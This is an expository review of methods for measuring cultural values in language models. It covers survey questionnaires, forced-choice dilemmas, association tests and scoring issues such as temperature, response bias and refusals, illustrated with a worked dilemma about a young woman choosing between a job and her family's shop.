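# Dilemmas, scenario judgments and stereotype associations as tests of cultural values in language models

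## What the probes measure and what "implicit" means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models for advice about marriage, work and money, and the advice can favor one culture's values over another's. Researchers can test for this with explicit or implicit measures. With an explicit measure, they name a value and ask the model to rate or endorse it, as in a survey questionnaire. With an implicit measure, they infer the value from the action the model picks in a dilemma, the advice it gives, the words it pairs, or the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

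Researchers usually test values indirectly because they distrust direct questions. A model asked about "tradition" or "equality" may give the answer most readers would approve of, but advise something different when a user asks for help with a problem.

Lena is 26 and wants to accept a job offer in another city. Her father wants her to stay and help run the family's shop. A researcher can turn this example into at least four tests.

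| Test | What the model receives | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire item | "A grown child should follow a parent's wishes about work. How far do you agree, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely)?" | The number |
| Forced-choice dilemma | Lena's situation, then: "What should she do? A: take the job in the other city. B: stay and help run the shop. Answer A or B." | The letter, usually over many runs |
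| Request for advice | "I'm 26 and have a job offer in another city. My father wants me to stay and help run the shop. What should I do?" | Which side the reply takes, in the view of a human reader or a second model |
| Unfinished sentence | "When a grown daughter and her father disagree about her job, the person who should decide is ..." | The words the model adds, or their probabilities |

An association test drops the story altogether. The model matches words such as "obedient" and "independent" with names typical of different groups.

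These items overlap, but the questionnaire is about a general rule, while the dilemma is about one woman who would have to make a sacrifice to follow it. A person could agree with the rule and still tell Lena to go, so a model that does the same has not necessarily contradicted itself. The dilemma also rules out the compromise that most advisers would look for first. Test designers do this on purpose. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) piloted a test of altruism with selfish, generous and balanced options, and removed the balanced option after the pilot models chose it every time.

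### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it computes a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the formula favours the leading token:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

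Suppose the logit of "A" in Lena's dilemma exceeds that of "B" by 1, and every other token is negligible. The model answers A in about 73% of runs at temperature 1 and about 88% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the leading token, so the answer is A every time. The usual score for such items is the pole share, the proportion of answers that fall on one chosen end of a value dimension. The same model would therefore score 0.73, 0.88 or 1 on the same item, depending on the temperature. A test at temperature 0 can't distinguish a slight lean from a strong one on any single dilemma, so it has to rely on variety across many dilemmas. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical output. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a set of value dilemmas for models, cite a trial by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one large open model at temperature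 0 produced 80 different texts.

Training shapes these probabilities in stages. Developers first train a model on very large amounts of text, which teaches it to continue documents. They then train it on instructions paired with good replies (instruction tuning), and usually on comparisons between better and worse replies. This later training makes a chatbot answer Lena's letter when it might otherwise have continued it. It can also shift the odds between A and B, so a test of a finished chatbot measures the combined influence of the text and the developers' choices.

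The later training also teaches models to refuse. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) put survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models, from small open ones such as Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5. Over three successive stages of later training, the open model OLMo-3-32B's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it still gave did not fall. The researchers also measured the probabilities that models gave to the answer options at the moment a refusal began. On sensitive questions, these matched the survey results slightly better than the answers models gave freely, 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gap is small, and the two scores come from different questions. Still, it is sometimes wrong to count a refusal as ignorance.

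### What psychologists mean by "implicit"

Research on language models took the word "implicit" from psychology, where its meaning was already in dispute. Many psychologists use it for responses that are automatic and hard to control. The best-known instrument, the Implicit Association Test, infers an association from how quickly people sort words into paired categories, on the theory that people responding quickly have little time to reconsider.

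Corneille and Hütter (2020) found three main meanings of "implicit" in *Implicit?*, their review of research on attitudes. The word can describe a procedure that doesn't ask respondents to report the attitude, it can mean "automatic", or it can refer to a theory of the mind in which attitudes rest on simple links between concepts. "Automatic" can itself mean unintended, effortless, unconscious or uncontrollable, and these properties don't reliably occur together. For example, someone can be aware of a reaction that they fail to suppress. Corneille and Hütter also cite evidence that people can influence their results on implicit tests and often know what the tests measure. They recommend that researchers stop using the word.

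Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, keep the term "implicit" but define it as "indirectly measured", which assumes nothing about mental processes. The definition is clear but hard to use consistently. Corneille and Hütter point out that Greenwald and Lai open the same article by referring to attitudes of which people "may lack awareness" and close it by warning readers against equating implicit with unconscious.

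Much of this work rests on the assumption that indirect tests reveal truer values than direct ones do. Corneille and Gawronski (2024) reject that assumption even for people, arguing in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* that it is usually better to ask directly.

Only the procedural meaning applies to models without trouble, because it depends on what the instructions ask and not on anything inside the respondent. The automatic meaning requires a difference between effortless and controlled processing, and it isn't clear that language models have one. Some of the literature uses the automatic meaning anyway, including the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), which describes implicit bias in models as unconscious and automatic. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel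 and colleagues, 2026) takes the more defensible view that for models the distinction between implicit and explicit is mainly one of method.

### Four senses for language models

Studies of models use "implicit" in at least four senses, often without saying which.

In the weakest sense, a probe is implicit if the prompt does not name the value. Lena's dilemma, for example, never mentions obedience or autonomy. This is a matter of degree, since an option like "respect her father's wishes" comes close to naming obedience. A capable model may also recognise the theme even if the value isn't named.

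A stronger claim is that a model's choices show its values. The model picks or recommends an action, and the researcher infers which value that action serves. Economists similarly treat purchases as evidence of what buyers want. The analogy is loose because the model gives up nothing when it chooses, and its choice has no consequences.

"Implicit" can also mean that the value, or more often a stereotype, appears in the associations a model makes. If a model keeps matching "obedient" with names from one country, it has learned a link between them, but the matches don't show whether it rates obedience as good.

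Finally, "implicit" can mean that the evidence comes from token probabilities or activations, the numbers that a model's internal layers compute while producing an answer, rather than from the model's written text. This sense depends on where the researcher looks, so it can apply to different test formats. Zahraei and colleagues used ordinary survey questions, which name their subject openly, but they measured an answer that the model did not write.

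| Test | Value unnamed | Shown in choices | Shown in associations | Beneath the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | No | No | No | Only if the researcher reads probabilities or activations |
| Forced-choice dilemma | Yes, if the options avoid value words | Yes | No | Same condition; easy for a one-letter answer |
| Advice or judgment on a scenario | Yes, if the scenario avoids value words | Yes | No | Same condition; harder, because the answer is long |
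| Association test | Usually | No | Yes | Same condition |
| Sentence completion | Usually | No | Yes | Same condition; common for single blanks |

This table lists no measure as automatic, because a model can deliberate even when the measure is indirect. Given a dilemma, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can note that the item sets a daughter's independence against family duty, weigh what a fair-minded adviser would say, and then choose A. The measure is indirect because the prompt did not ask about the value, but the model reached its answer as deliberately as it does anything. Andric asked for a single letter to suppress such rationalising. That removes the written deliberation, but a short answer can still be controlled. Oldenhof and colleagues note that a model draws on the same parameters whether it matches words or fills in a rating scale. They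 leave open how reasoning steps affect the results.

Association tests for models lack the meaningful response times that the original human tests use to measure automaticity, even though they seem the best candidates for measuring it. Andric therefore warns that the "IAT" scores in that study reflect explicit semantic associations.

Oldenhof and colleagues gave people a test that researchers had designed for language models. It used words from Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that grew up among young people in multicultural cities. Forty native Dutch speakers matched Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents with one of two first names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants matched every Straattaal word with the name typical of people with a migration background and every standard word with the other name.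 They had apparently spotted the two categories and applied a rule. If people can complete the test by conscious sorting, a model's high score on it is not evidence of automatic association.

### The value frameworks

A test of cultural values also needs a list of values and some idea of what a culture is. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. Instead, the papers represented culture through their datasets, most often using region or language as a proxy. Researchers mostly take their lists of values from four bodies of cross-cultural research.

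Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite values tend to conflict. Lena's wish expresses self-direction, while her father's claim draws on conformity and tradition, which are on the opposite side of the circle.

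The Inglehart–Welzel axes come from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Lena's case involves both axes, because deference to parents falls toward the traditional end of the first and personal choice toward the self-expression end of the second.

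Geert Hofstede's model began with surveys of IBM employees and now has six dimensions. Two are relevant to Lena: individualism versus collectivism, and power distance, which is the degree to which people accept that power is unequal.

The GLOBE project surveyed managers in 62 societies about culture and leadership. It scores societies on nine dimensions and sorts them into ten clusters, such as Nordic Europe and Confucian Asia. A cluster is a group of countries, so a model can resemble one but can't score high or low on it.

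Didenko and colleagues hold that results cannot be translated between the first three frameworks, because a position on Schwartz's self-direction has no counterpart on a scale from sacred to secular. Schwartz's ten values describe the priorities of individual people, while Hofstede's dimensions come from differences between national averages and need not hold within a nation. Their scales also differ. Hofstede's formulas contain a constant that the researcher can set freely, so only the difference between two groups' scores is meaningful.

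A single choice, such as "take the job", could count toward self-direction, self-expression, individualism or low power distance, depending on the scoring scheme. One could use country data to convert scores on one dimension into scores on another, since countries that score high on individualism also tend to score high on self-expression. But applying that conversion to a model would assume that its answers correlate the way national averages do, which may not be true.

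### Knowledge, stereotype and preference

If a model answers that Lena should stay, the answer might reflect knowledge of what families in her country expect, a cliché about those families, or a tendency to favour parental authority whoever asks. Studies that report "cultural alignment" often don't distinguish these explanations, and doing so depends mostly on how the researcher words and scores the item.

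A test of cultural knowledge needs an answer key. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 items from published profiles of 75 countries. In one item, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented norm is to set it aside and open it later. A model that answers "open it now" is wrong according to the profile, though plenty of Indonesians may do just that. Lena's dilemma names no country, and both of its options are legitimate, so it has no answer key. This makes it a contrastive item, and a pole share of 0.9 on such items is neither better nor worse than one of 0.2.

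Without the word "Indonesia", the birthday party scenario has no basis for its answer key, so the answer shows what the model assumes by default. Arif and colleagues compared scenarios with and without a named country on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. With no country named, the models' free-form advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. With the country named, the models recognised norms more often than they applied them. They picked the documented behaviour from two options in 76% to 87% of cases, but their free-form advice matched it in only 58% to 75%.

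A stereotype is harder to detect because it often resembles knowledge. The test is whether the model's answer matches what people in the country now say or an exaggerated picture of them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of GPT-5.4 and models from the Claude and Gemini families, compared advice on personal dilemmas with World Values Survey data from ten countries. The advice was more individualist than the survey answers overall, but for Japan it was less individualist than the survey answers. The audit attributes this to the models drawing on a traditional image of Japan that current survey answers don't support.

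Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, directly measured how much models exaggerate differences between countries. They had four open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-2-13B) answer six WVS questions for six countries, telling them only that the respondent was born in and lives in a given country. The differences between countries in the models' answers were 184% to 461% as large as those among real respondents.

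More detail about the respondent does not necessarily help. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models profiles of real WVS respondents, including age, education and occupation. GPT-5.1's average correlation with those people's actual answers rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of the respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A model can therefore match respondents well on average while missing how individuals differ from their group.

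Preference, finally, means a stable tendency to choose the same way across many contrastive items when the prompt supplies no country, role or correct answer. The term does not imply feelings or convictions behind the choices. A prompt such as "You are a father in Mumbai" therefore cannot reveal the model's preference by itself, because the answer mixes accurate information about such fathers with assumptions about them.

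Real users complicate this further because they may accept a cultural norm, negotiate it or depart from it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) therefore treats cultural norms and personal preferences as separate signals. Lena already knows what her father expects, so if she asks a model for advice and it recites her country's norm, it demonstrates cultural knowledge but tells her nothing new.

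## Value questionnaires given directly to models

The simplest way to look for a model's values is to give it a survey written for people. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that did this, nine of them with questions from the World Values Survey. Indirect tests share some of the weaknesses of questionnaires.

### From ten answers to a point on a map

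In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map alongside 107 countries and territories. The models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) are now old, but later studies still use the method.

A position on the map comes from ten survey questions. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national priorities and the qualities children should learn. The researchers told each model to answer as "an average human being" and to reply with only a number or an option. They set the temperature to 0 and, for every model except GPT-3, averaged over ten versions of the instruction, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". Three steps turn the answers into coordinates:

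1. Put each answer on a common scale by subtracting the human average for that question and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread: z = (answer − mean) / standard deviation.
2. Multiply the ten z-scores by ten weights and add them up. One set of weights gives the first component, PC1, and another gives the second, PC2. The weights come from a principal component analysis of 393,536 survey responses, a technique that looks for the combinations of questions on which people differ most.
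3. Rescale the results to match the published map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38, and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular values. The two components capture 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models at the same point can still answer many of the questions differently.

All five models leaned toward self-expression and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models that they were born in and lived in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' survey positions from 2.42 map units to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o may have exaggerated how Finland differs from other countries, as Chae and colleagues later found other models doing with national differences.

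The default position is also hard to interpret. The prompt asks GPT-4o to answer as an average human being, but its answers resemble those of Finns, who aren't typical of people worldwide. GPT-4o may have a leaning of its own, or it may just be bad at guessing what people worldwide think. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that some survey questions are more about respondents' experience than their values. GPT-4o can do little except guess at these, because it has never signed a petition and has no nationality to be proud of, so its answers have to describe an imaginary person.

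### Newer models and other surveys

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) put the ten map questions to GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and asked each model for the probability of every answer option, which is easier to compare with survey percentages than a single answer. When the prompt named one of 40 countries, the models generally placed it close to its latest surveyed position, though several years behind. They captured only part of the change that the surveys had recorded since about 1999, and rarely reproduced reversals in a country's direction. These results measure what the models know about cultures rather than which values they prefer.

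*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extended Tao and colleagues' work to open-weight models such as GPT-OSS-120B and used software to search for better country prompts. The models' default answers again leaned Western. The optimised prompts often reduced this lean, but for some countries the answers remained far from the country's survey position.

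The country closest to a model on a cultural map can still be far from it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, queried 106 models 150,000 times each and converted the answers, along with those of about 95,000 WVS respondents, into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Most models were farther from their closest country than any two national groups were from each other. A two-dimensional map can hide differences of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country, but variation across repeated runs of one model is different from disagreement among individuals.

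Studies also disagree about which values models favour. Zhang and colleagues found that the large closed models were mostly closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that in earlier work using Schwartz's theory, models favoured universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and rejected power and achievement. The studies used different models and questions, and either difference could explain the conflicting results on power.

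Hofstede's questionnaire also can't give the true distance between a model and a country, because nobody has published the constants in the formulas behind the official country scores (Asseri and Asseri, 2026, *Calibrated to Whom?*). In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's 24 questions to eight models and compared the scores with those of six countries. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored closest to the United States, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scored closest to Iran. Luther and Brown set the constants so that each dimension centred on 50, and a different choice could change which country is nearest.

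Asseri and Asseri avoided this by comparing a model only with itself. They tested JEV, which returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text, in the roles of matched Saudi and American respondents. In English, the difference between JEV's two profiles, measured along the direction of the published Saudi–American difference, was 87% as large. But on long-term orientation, the profiles differed in the opposite direction from the published scores. JEV's answers were almost identical every time, so this error was not random noise.

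### How stable is a position?

Researchers seldom check whether a questionnaire gives the same result twice. Didenko and colleagues found reliability statistics in only three of the fourteen studies of value tests they reviewed. One of the three, Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure on twelve models. Three were proprietary (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and nine were open (AceGPT-7B, Gemma2-2B, Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi3-Mini, Yi-6B and three sizes of Qwen2.5).

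They gave the instructions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, with ten wordings of each. They also repeated one neutral version ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

Suppose one model's answers on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5 across repeats and 1.0 across wordings, while the models' average answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. The ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25, so the noise is larger than the differences the question is meant to measure.

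The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 valid combinations of model and question (42%). GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on two. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer for 25 of 29 alternative wordings of the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable.

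The models' general Western lean held up in these tests. Under neutral instructions, all ten models with a full set of answers landed in the self-expression half of the map, including the Chinese-developed Qwen2.5 and Yi models. Their exact coordinates were much too unstable to support a claim that one model is more Dutch and another more Swedish.

The ratio shows only whether a question can distinguish models from each other, because its denominator is the spread between models, not between countries. If all the models lean the same way, a question can fail that test and still distinguish them from Jordanians. The broad lean can therefore be valid even though so many individual measurements fail.

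Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that the makeup of the training data explains the lean, because the Qwen models were trained on large amounts of Chinese text. AceGPT-7B, which its developers adapted to Arabic, would have been a useful test, but it has no position on the map because it refused the question on national pride. All the questions were in English, so these models might answer differently in Chinese or Arabic.

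Libovický studied how researchers extract answers, putting 143 WVS questions to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The study rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured their mean squared difference from national averages. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. When Mistral 7B reasoned step by step, its distance from the United States was 0.022 if the software sampled its words at random, but 0.188 if the software always took the most probable word. Changing this one setting moved the model from about as close to the United States as other Western countries are to much farther away than Germany is from Iran. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten.

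Close averages can also hide unusual combinations of answers. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how closely models reproduced such correlations. Every model was farther from the human pattern (1.1 to 2.1) than any two countries were from each other (0.64 to 0.95). Mistral 7B's best match on averages scored 1.62 on this measure because its answers were too strongly correlated. Each run put all the questions in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

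### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Repeating a question doesn't expose a habit that stays the same every time. One such habit is a preference for one end of the scale whatever the statement says. To detect it, a researcher needs a statement and its reverse, such as "A grown child should follow a parent's wishes about work" and "A grown child should choose work freely, whatever the parents wish". Here are three possible respondents on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree):

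| Respondent | Statement | Reverse | Estimated deference to parents | Estimated response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The deference estimate is 3 + (statement − reverse) / 2, and the bias estimate is (statement + reverse) / 2 − 3. A questionnaire with only the first statement would make B look more deferential than C, although the two differ only in which end of the scale their answers lean toward.

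Psychologists call the tendency to say yes acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that its size in people is about 10%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models have a strong bias toward yes and others toward no.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much response bias affects models' questionnaire answers. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models 29 instruments for personality and risk preference, though none for cultural values. On a personality questionnaire, people who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Across models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Under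 their statistical model, the share of variation due to response bias is (1 + r) / 2, where r is this correlation, which gives 9–16% for humans and 81–90% for models.

The 81–90% figures describe differences between respondents, not the share of any one answer that is due to bias, and they would not reflect a trait that all models shared equally. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. They averaged 0.23 on an index, compared with 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for human respondents.

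Response bias can also make a bad questionnaire look reliable. If every item is worded in the same direction, a model that tends to give high ratings will answer consistently whatever the items say. Among Meyer and colleagues' instruments, the models' consistency was high when few or no items were reversed and about zero when half were. The same pattern appeared in tasks where the model chose between lotteries, so replacing ratings with choices doesn't solve the problem.

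The ten map questions contain no reversed pairs. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini all gave the maximum score of 10 for the justifiability of homosexuality, which could reflect either approval or a tendency to choose high numbers. Researchers partly correct for this problem in Schwartz's questionnaires by subtracting each respondent's average rating from all of that respondent's scores, which removes a uniform preference for high or low numbers.

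### The case against asking directly, and the case for it

Refusals tend to affect the questions that distinguish cultures best. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can make the answers noisier. AceGPT-7B refused a question about God's importance, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead, and this became the noisiest of the ten questions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a bigger change by turning survey items into descriptions of situations.

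A model can also avoid taking a side without refusing, because the question about authority lets respondents say they don't mind either way, and most rating scales have a middle option. A 3 out of 5 might be a moderate opinion or an evasion. A score in the middle can even come from someone who never chose the middle option, as respondents B and C show.

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is a separate problem. A respondent who wants to seem kind will agree with "I help others" and disagree with "I ignore others' needs". Reversed items don't detect this bias because the two answers are consistent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers moved up to 1.2 standard deviations toward the desirable end as the models received more of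 a questionnaire. The effect was larger in more capable models.

Models may also know the questionnaire already. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires and found some of the strongest signs of memorisation for the PVQ-40, which measures Schwartz values. GPT-5 supplied the missing keyword in 79% of items. When told to produce a particular score, it missed by 0.1 points on average, while random answers would have missed by about two. This shows that GPT-5 can tailor its answers, but not whether it does so without being asked. Most models could also name the trait that an item measures, but this is weaker evidence that they know the questionnaire, because the wording often reveals the trait.

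An advantage of questionnaires is that psychologists have spent decades testing their wording, and tens of thousands of people have answered them. Few dilemmas written for language models have a comparable human sample. Researchers lose part of this advantage when they edit the questions. Libovický dropped items about personal experience and changed "your life" to "human life", and Luther and Brown altered every question slightly to get answers from all their models.

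Questionnaires can also show whether a set of values are consistent with one another. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) used a 57-item successor to the PVQ-40 that divides Schwartz's circle into 19 values. They tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, and compared them with 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

With only the standard instructions, the models did not reproduce the circular pattern of people's answers. Their answers either hardly varied from run to run or were inconsistent across items about the same value. The researchers then added one line telling the model to answer as a person who cares about a particular thing, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The mismatch with the human circle, where 0 is a perfect fit, fell from 0.42–0.92 to 0.10–0.23. The models rated the assigned value highest, its neighbours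 on the circle next, and the values opposite it lowest.

The added line never mentioned most of the 19 values, so the models must have learned how human values relate to each other. But the coherent pattern appeared only after the researchers told the model whom to imitate. This is good evidence that a model can imitate a person with consistent values, but much weaker evidence that it has consistent values by default.

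## Forced-choice dilemmas and how their answers are scored

A forced-choice dilemma makes a model choose between an action that serves one value and an action that serves another, whereas a questionnaire lets it rate every value highly. But a choice between a good option and a bad one reveals little about a model's values, and a poor scoring rule can give an undecided model the same score as one with firm rules.

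### Writing an item

The writer of a dilemma starts with two conflicting values, and Schwartz's circle is a convenient source of them. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) derived 12 pairs from it. Four set power or achievement against universalism or benevolence, six set self-direction or stimulation against security, conformity or tradition, and two set hedonism against conformity or tradition, its main opponents. For each pair, the researchers wrote a scenario about public life, one about work and one about private life, so that no result depends on a single topic.

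The next step is to write a situation in which a person can't serve both values. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) gives each of its 1,360 everyday dilemmas a background, a conflict point and a question. In one of them, you are a guest at a friend's house and dislike the food. The friend has put a lot of effort into the meal. Do you force yourself to eat it? The conflict point matters most, because without the friend's effort the question would only be about taste. The item still allows a compromise, since most guests would eat a little and praise the rest.

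The two options should match in length, tone and legitimacy. If one sounds kinder or more modern, a model can choose it for that reason alone. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) addressed this problem for personality statements in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement sounds from 1 to 9, then paired statements whose ratings differed by at most 0.18. Nine models answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The second instruction shifted scores a lot on ordinary rating scales, but much less with the matched pairs. Length also needs checking, because Didenko and colleagues found that the second option in their own items was on average longer and more hedged, and was usually the one they counted.

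People then check the draft, judging whether anyone would really face the situation, whether each option serves the intended value, and whether one option is plainly better. Models can do part of this work. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) kept a dilemma only if two models independently named the same pair of Schwartz values for its two sides and both rated the fit as high. This catches unclear dilemmas with little effort, but two models can misread a dilemma in the same way.

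Finally, the researcher fixes the scoring rule before testing any model, so that they can't choose the rule by the score it produces. Suppose a model refuses to answer in eight of ten runs and picks the counted option in the other two. Its pole share is 1.0 if refusals are excluded, 0.6 if each refusal counts as half, and 0.2 if refusals count against the pole.

### A bad item and its repair

Here is a poor version of the dilemma about Lena and the family shop:

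> Lena, 26, has finally landed her dream job in another city. Her controlling father, who is ill, demands that she stay in the family's struggling shop. What should she do?
> A: Follow her heart and build the independent life she deserves.
> B: Obey him.

"Dream job", "controlling" and "deserves" reveal which side the writer is on. "Independent" and "obey" nearly name the values, so the item is barely an implicit measure. The options also differ in length, with ten words in A and two in B. The father's illness is a less obvious fault, because choosing B may reflect only the view that someone should look after a sick man, which is benevolence and has little to do with obedience or tradition.

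A repaired version could read:

> A firm in another city has offered Lena, 26, a full-time job. Her father wants her to work full-time in the shop that his parents opened. She cannot do both and must decide today. What should she do?
> A: Take the job and tell her father she is leaving.
> B: Join the shop and tell the firm she is staying.

Both options now have ten words, state an action and mention an awkward conversation. Choosing B could still express either conformity, because her father wants it, or tradition, because the shop has been in the family for two generations. The two values are neighbours on the circle, so a researcher can reasonably score the item as self-direction against that side of the circle, but not against either value alone. The item also doesn't mention pay. A model's choice of A may therefore reflect an assumption that the firm pays better, so another draft should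 probably make the salaries equal.

### Pole share

The simplest score is the pole share, the fraction of runs in which a model chooses the option that represents the counted pole. If self-direction is the counted pole and a model chooses the city for Lena in 21 of 30 runs, its pole share on that item is 0.7. The score for a value dimension is the average over its items.

Much of the method comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Its item set, MoralChoice, has 687 clear and 680 ambiguous scenarios built around ten rules of common morality, such as not killing and not deceiving. In one clear scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or speed up and hit them. In an ambiguous one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. Only the ambiguous scenarios are contrastive items. The clear ones have a right answer,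 so they serve as a control. If a model answers inconsistently about running over a pedestrian, its inconsistency about assisted suicide probably doesn't reflect moral doubt.

Scherrer and colleagues put every scenario to the models in six forms, using three question styles with the options in both orders. Depending on the style, a model answered with a letter, repeated its chosen option word for word, or said yes or no to whether it preferred one option to the other. The researchers sampled five or ten answers per form at temperature 1 and averaged the results. Most of the 28 models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and split fairly evenly in the ambiguous ones. A few, including GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's text-bison-001, had clear preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, and these three agreed closely with one another. The researchers suspected that training on human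 preferences had caused this. The models are all long out of date, but later instruments kept the six forms.

*CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied the forced-choice method to culture. It has 2,953 two-option items covering Hofstede's six dimensions in seven areas of life, such as family, work and wellness. GPT-4 wrote a first batch from instructions alone, then wrote more with some of those items as examples. Research students checked that the situations were natural and that the options represented opposite ends of the dimension, but their checking rules did not cover whether the options were equally attractive. Some items are hardly dilemmas. One, about whether long-term job satisfaction matters more than immediate perks and recognition, would fit just as well in a questionnaire.

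Wang and colleagues tested 17 models in late 2023. Most leaned toward low power distance, long-term planning and indulgence, and were near the middle on individualism. GPT-4's pole share for high power distance was 0.24, and Baichuan2-13B-Chat's was 0.54. The models resembled rich Western countries more than other countries, but the comparison is weak because it treats a country's Hofstede score, divided by 100, as a pole share, although nobody in those countries had answered CDEval's questions. The constants in Hofstede's formulas are arbitrary, so a power distance score of 40 doesn't mean that people in that country would choose the high-power-distance option 40% of the time.

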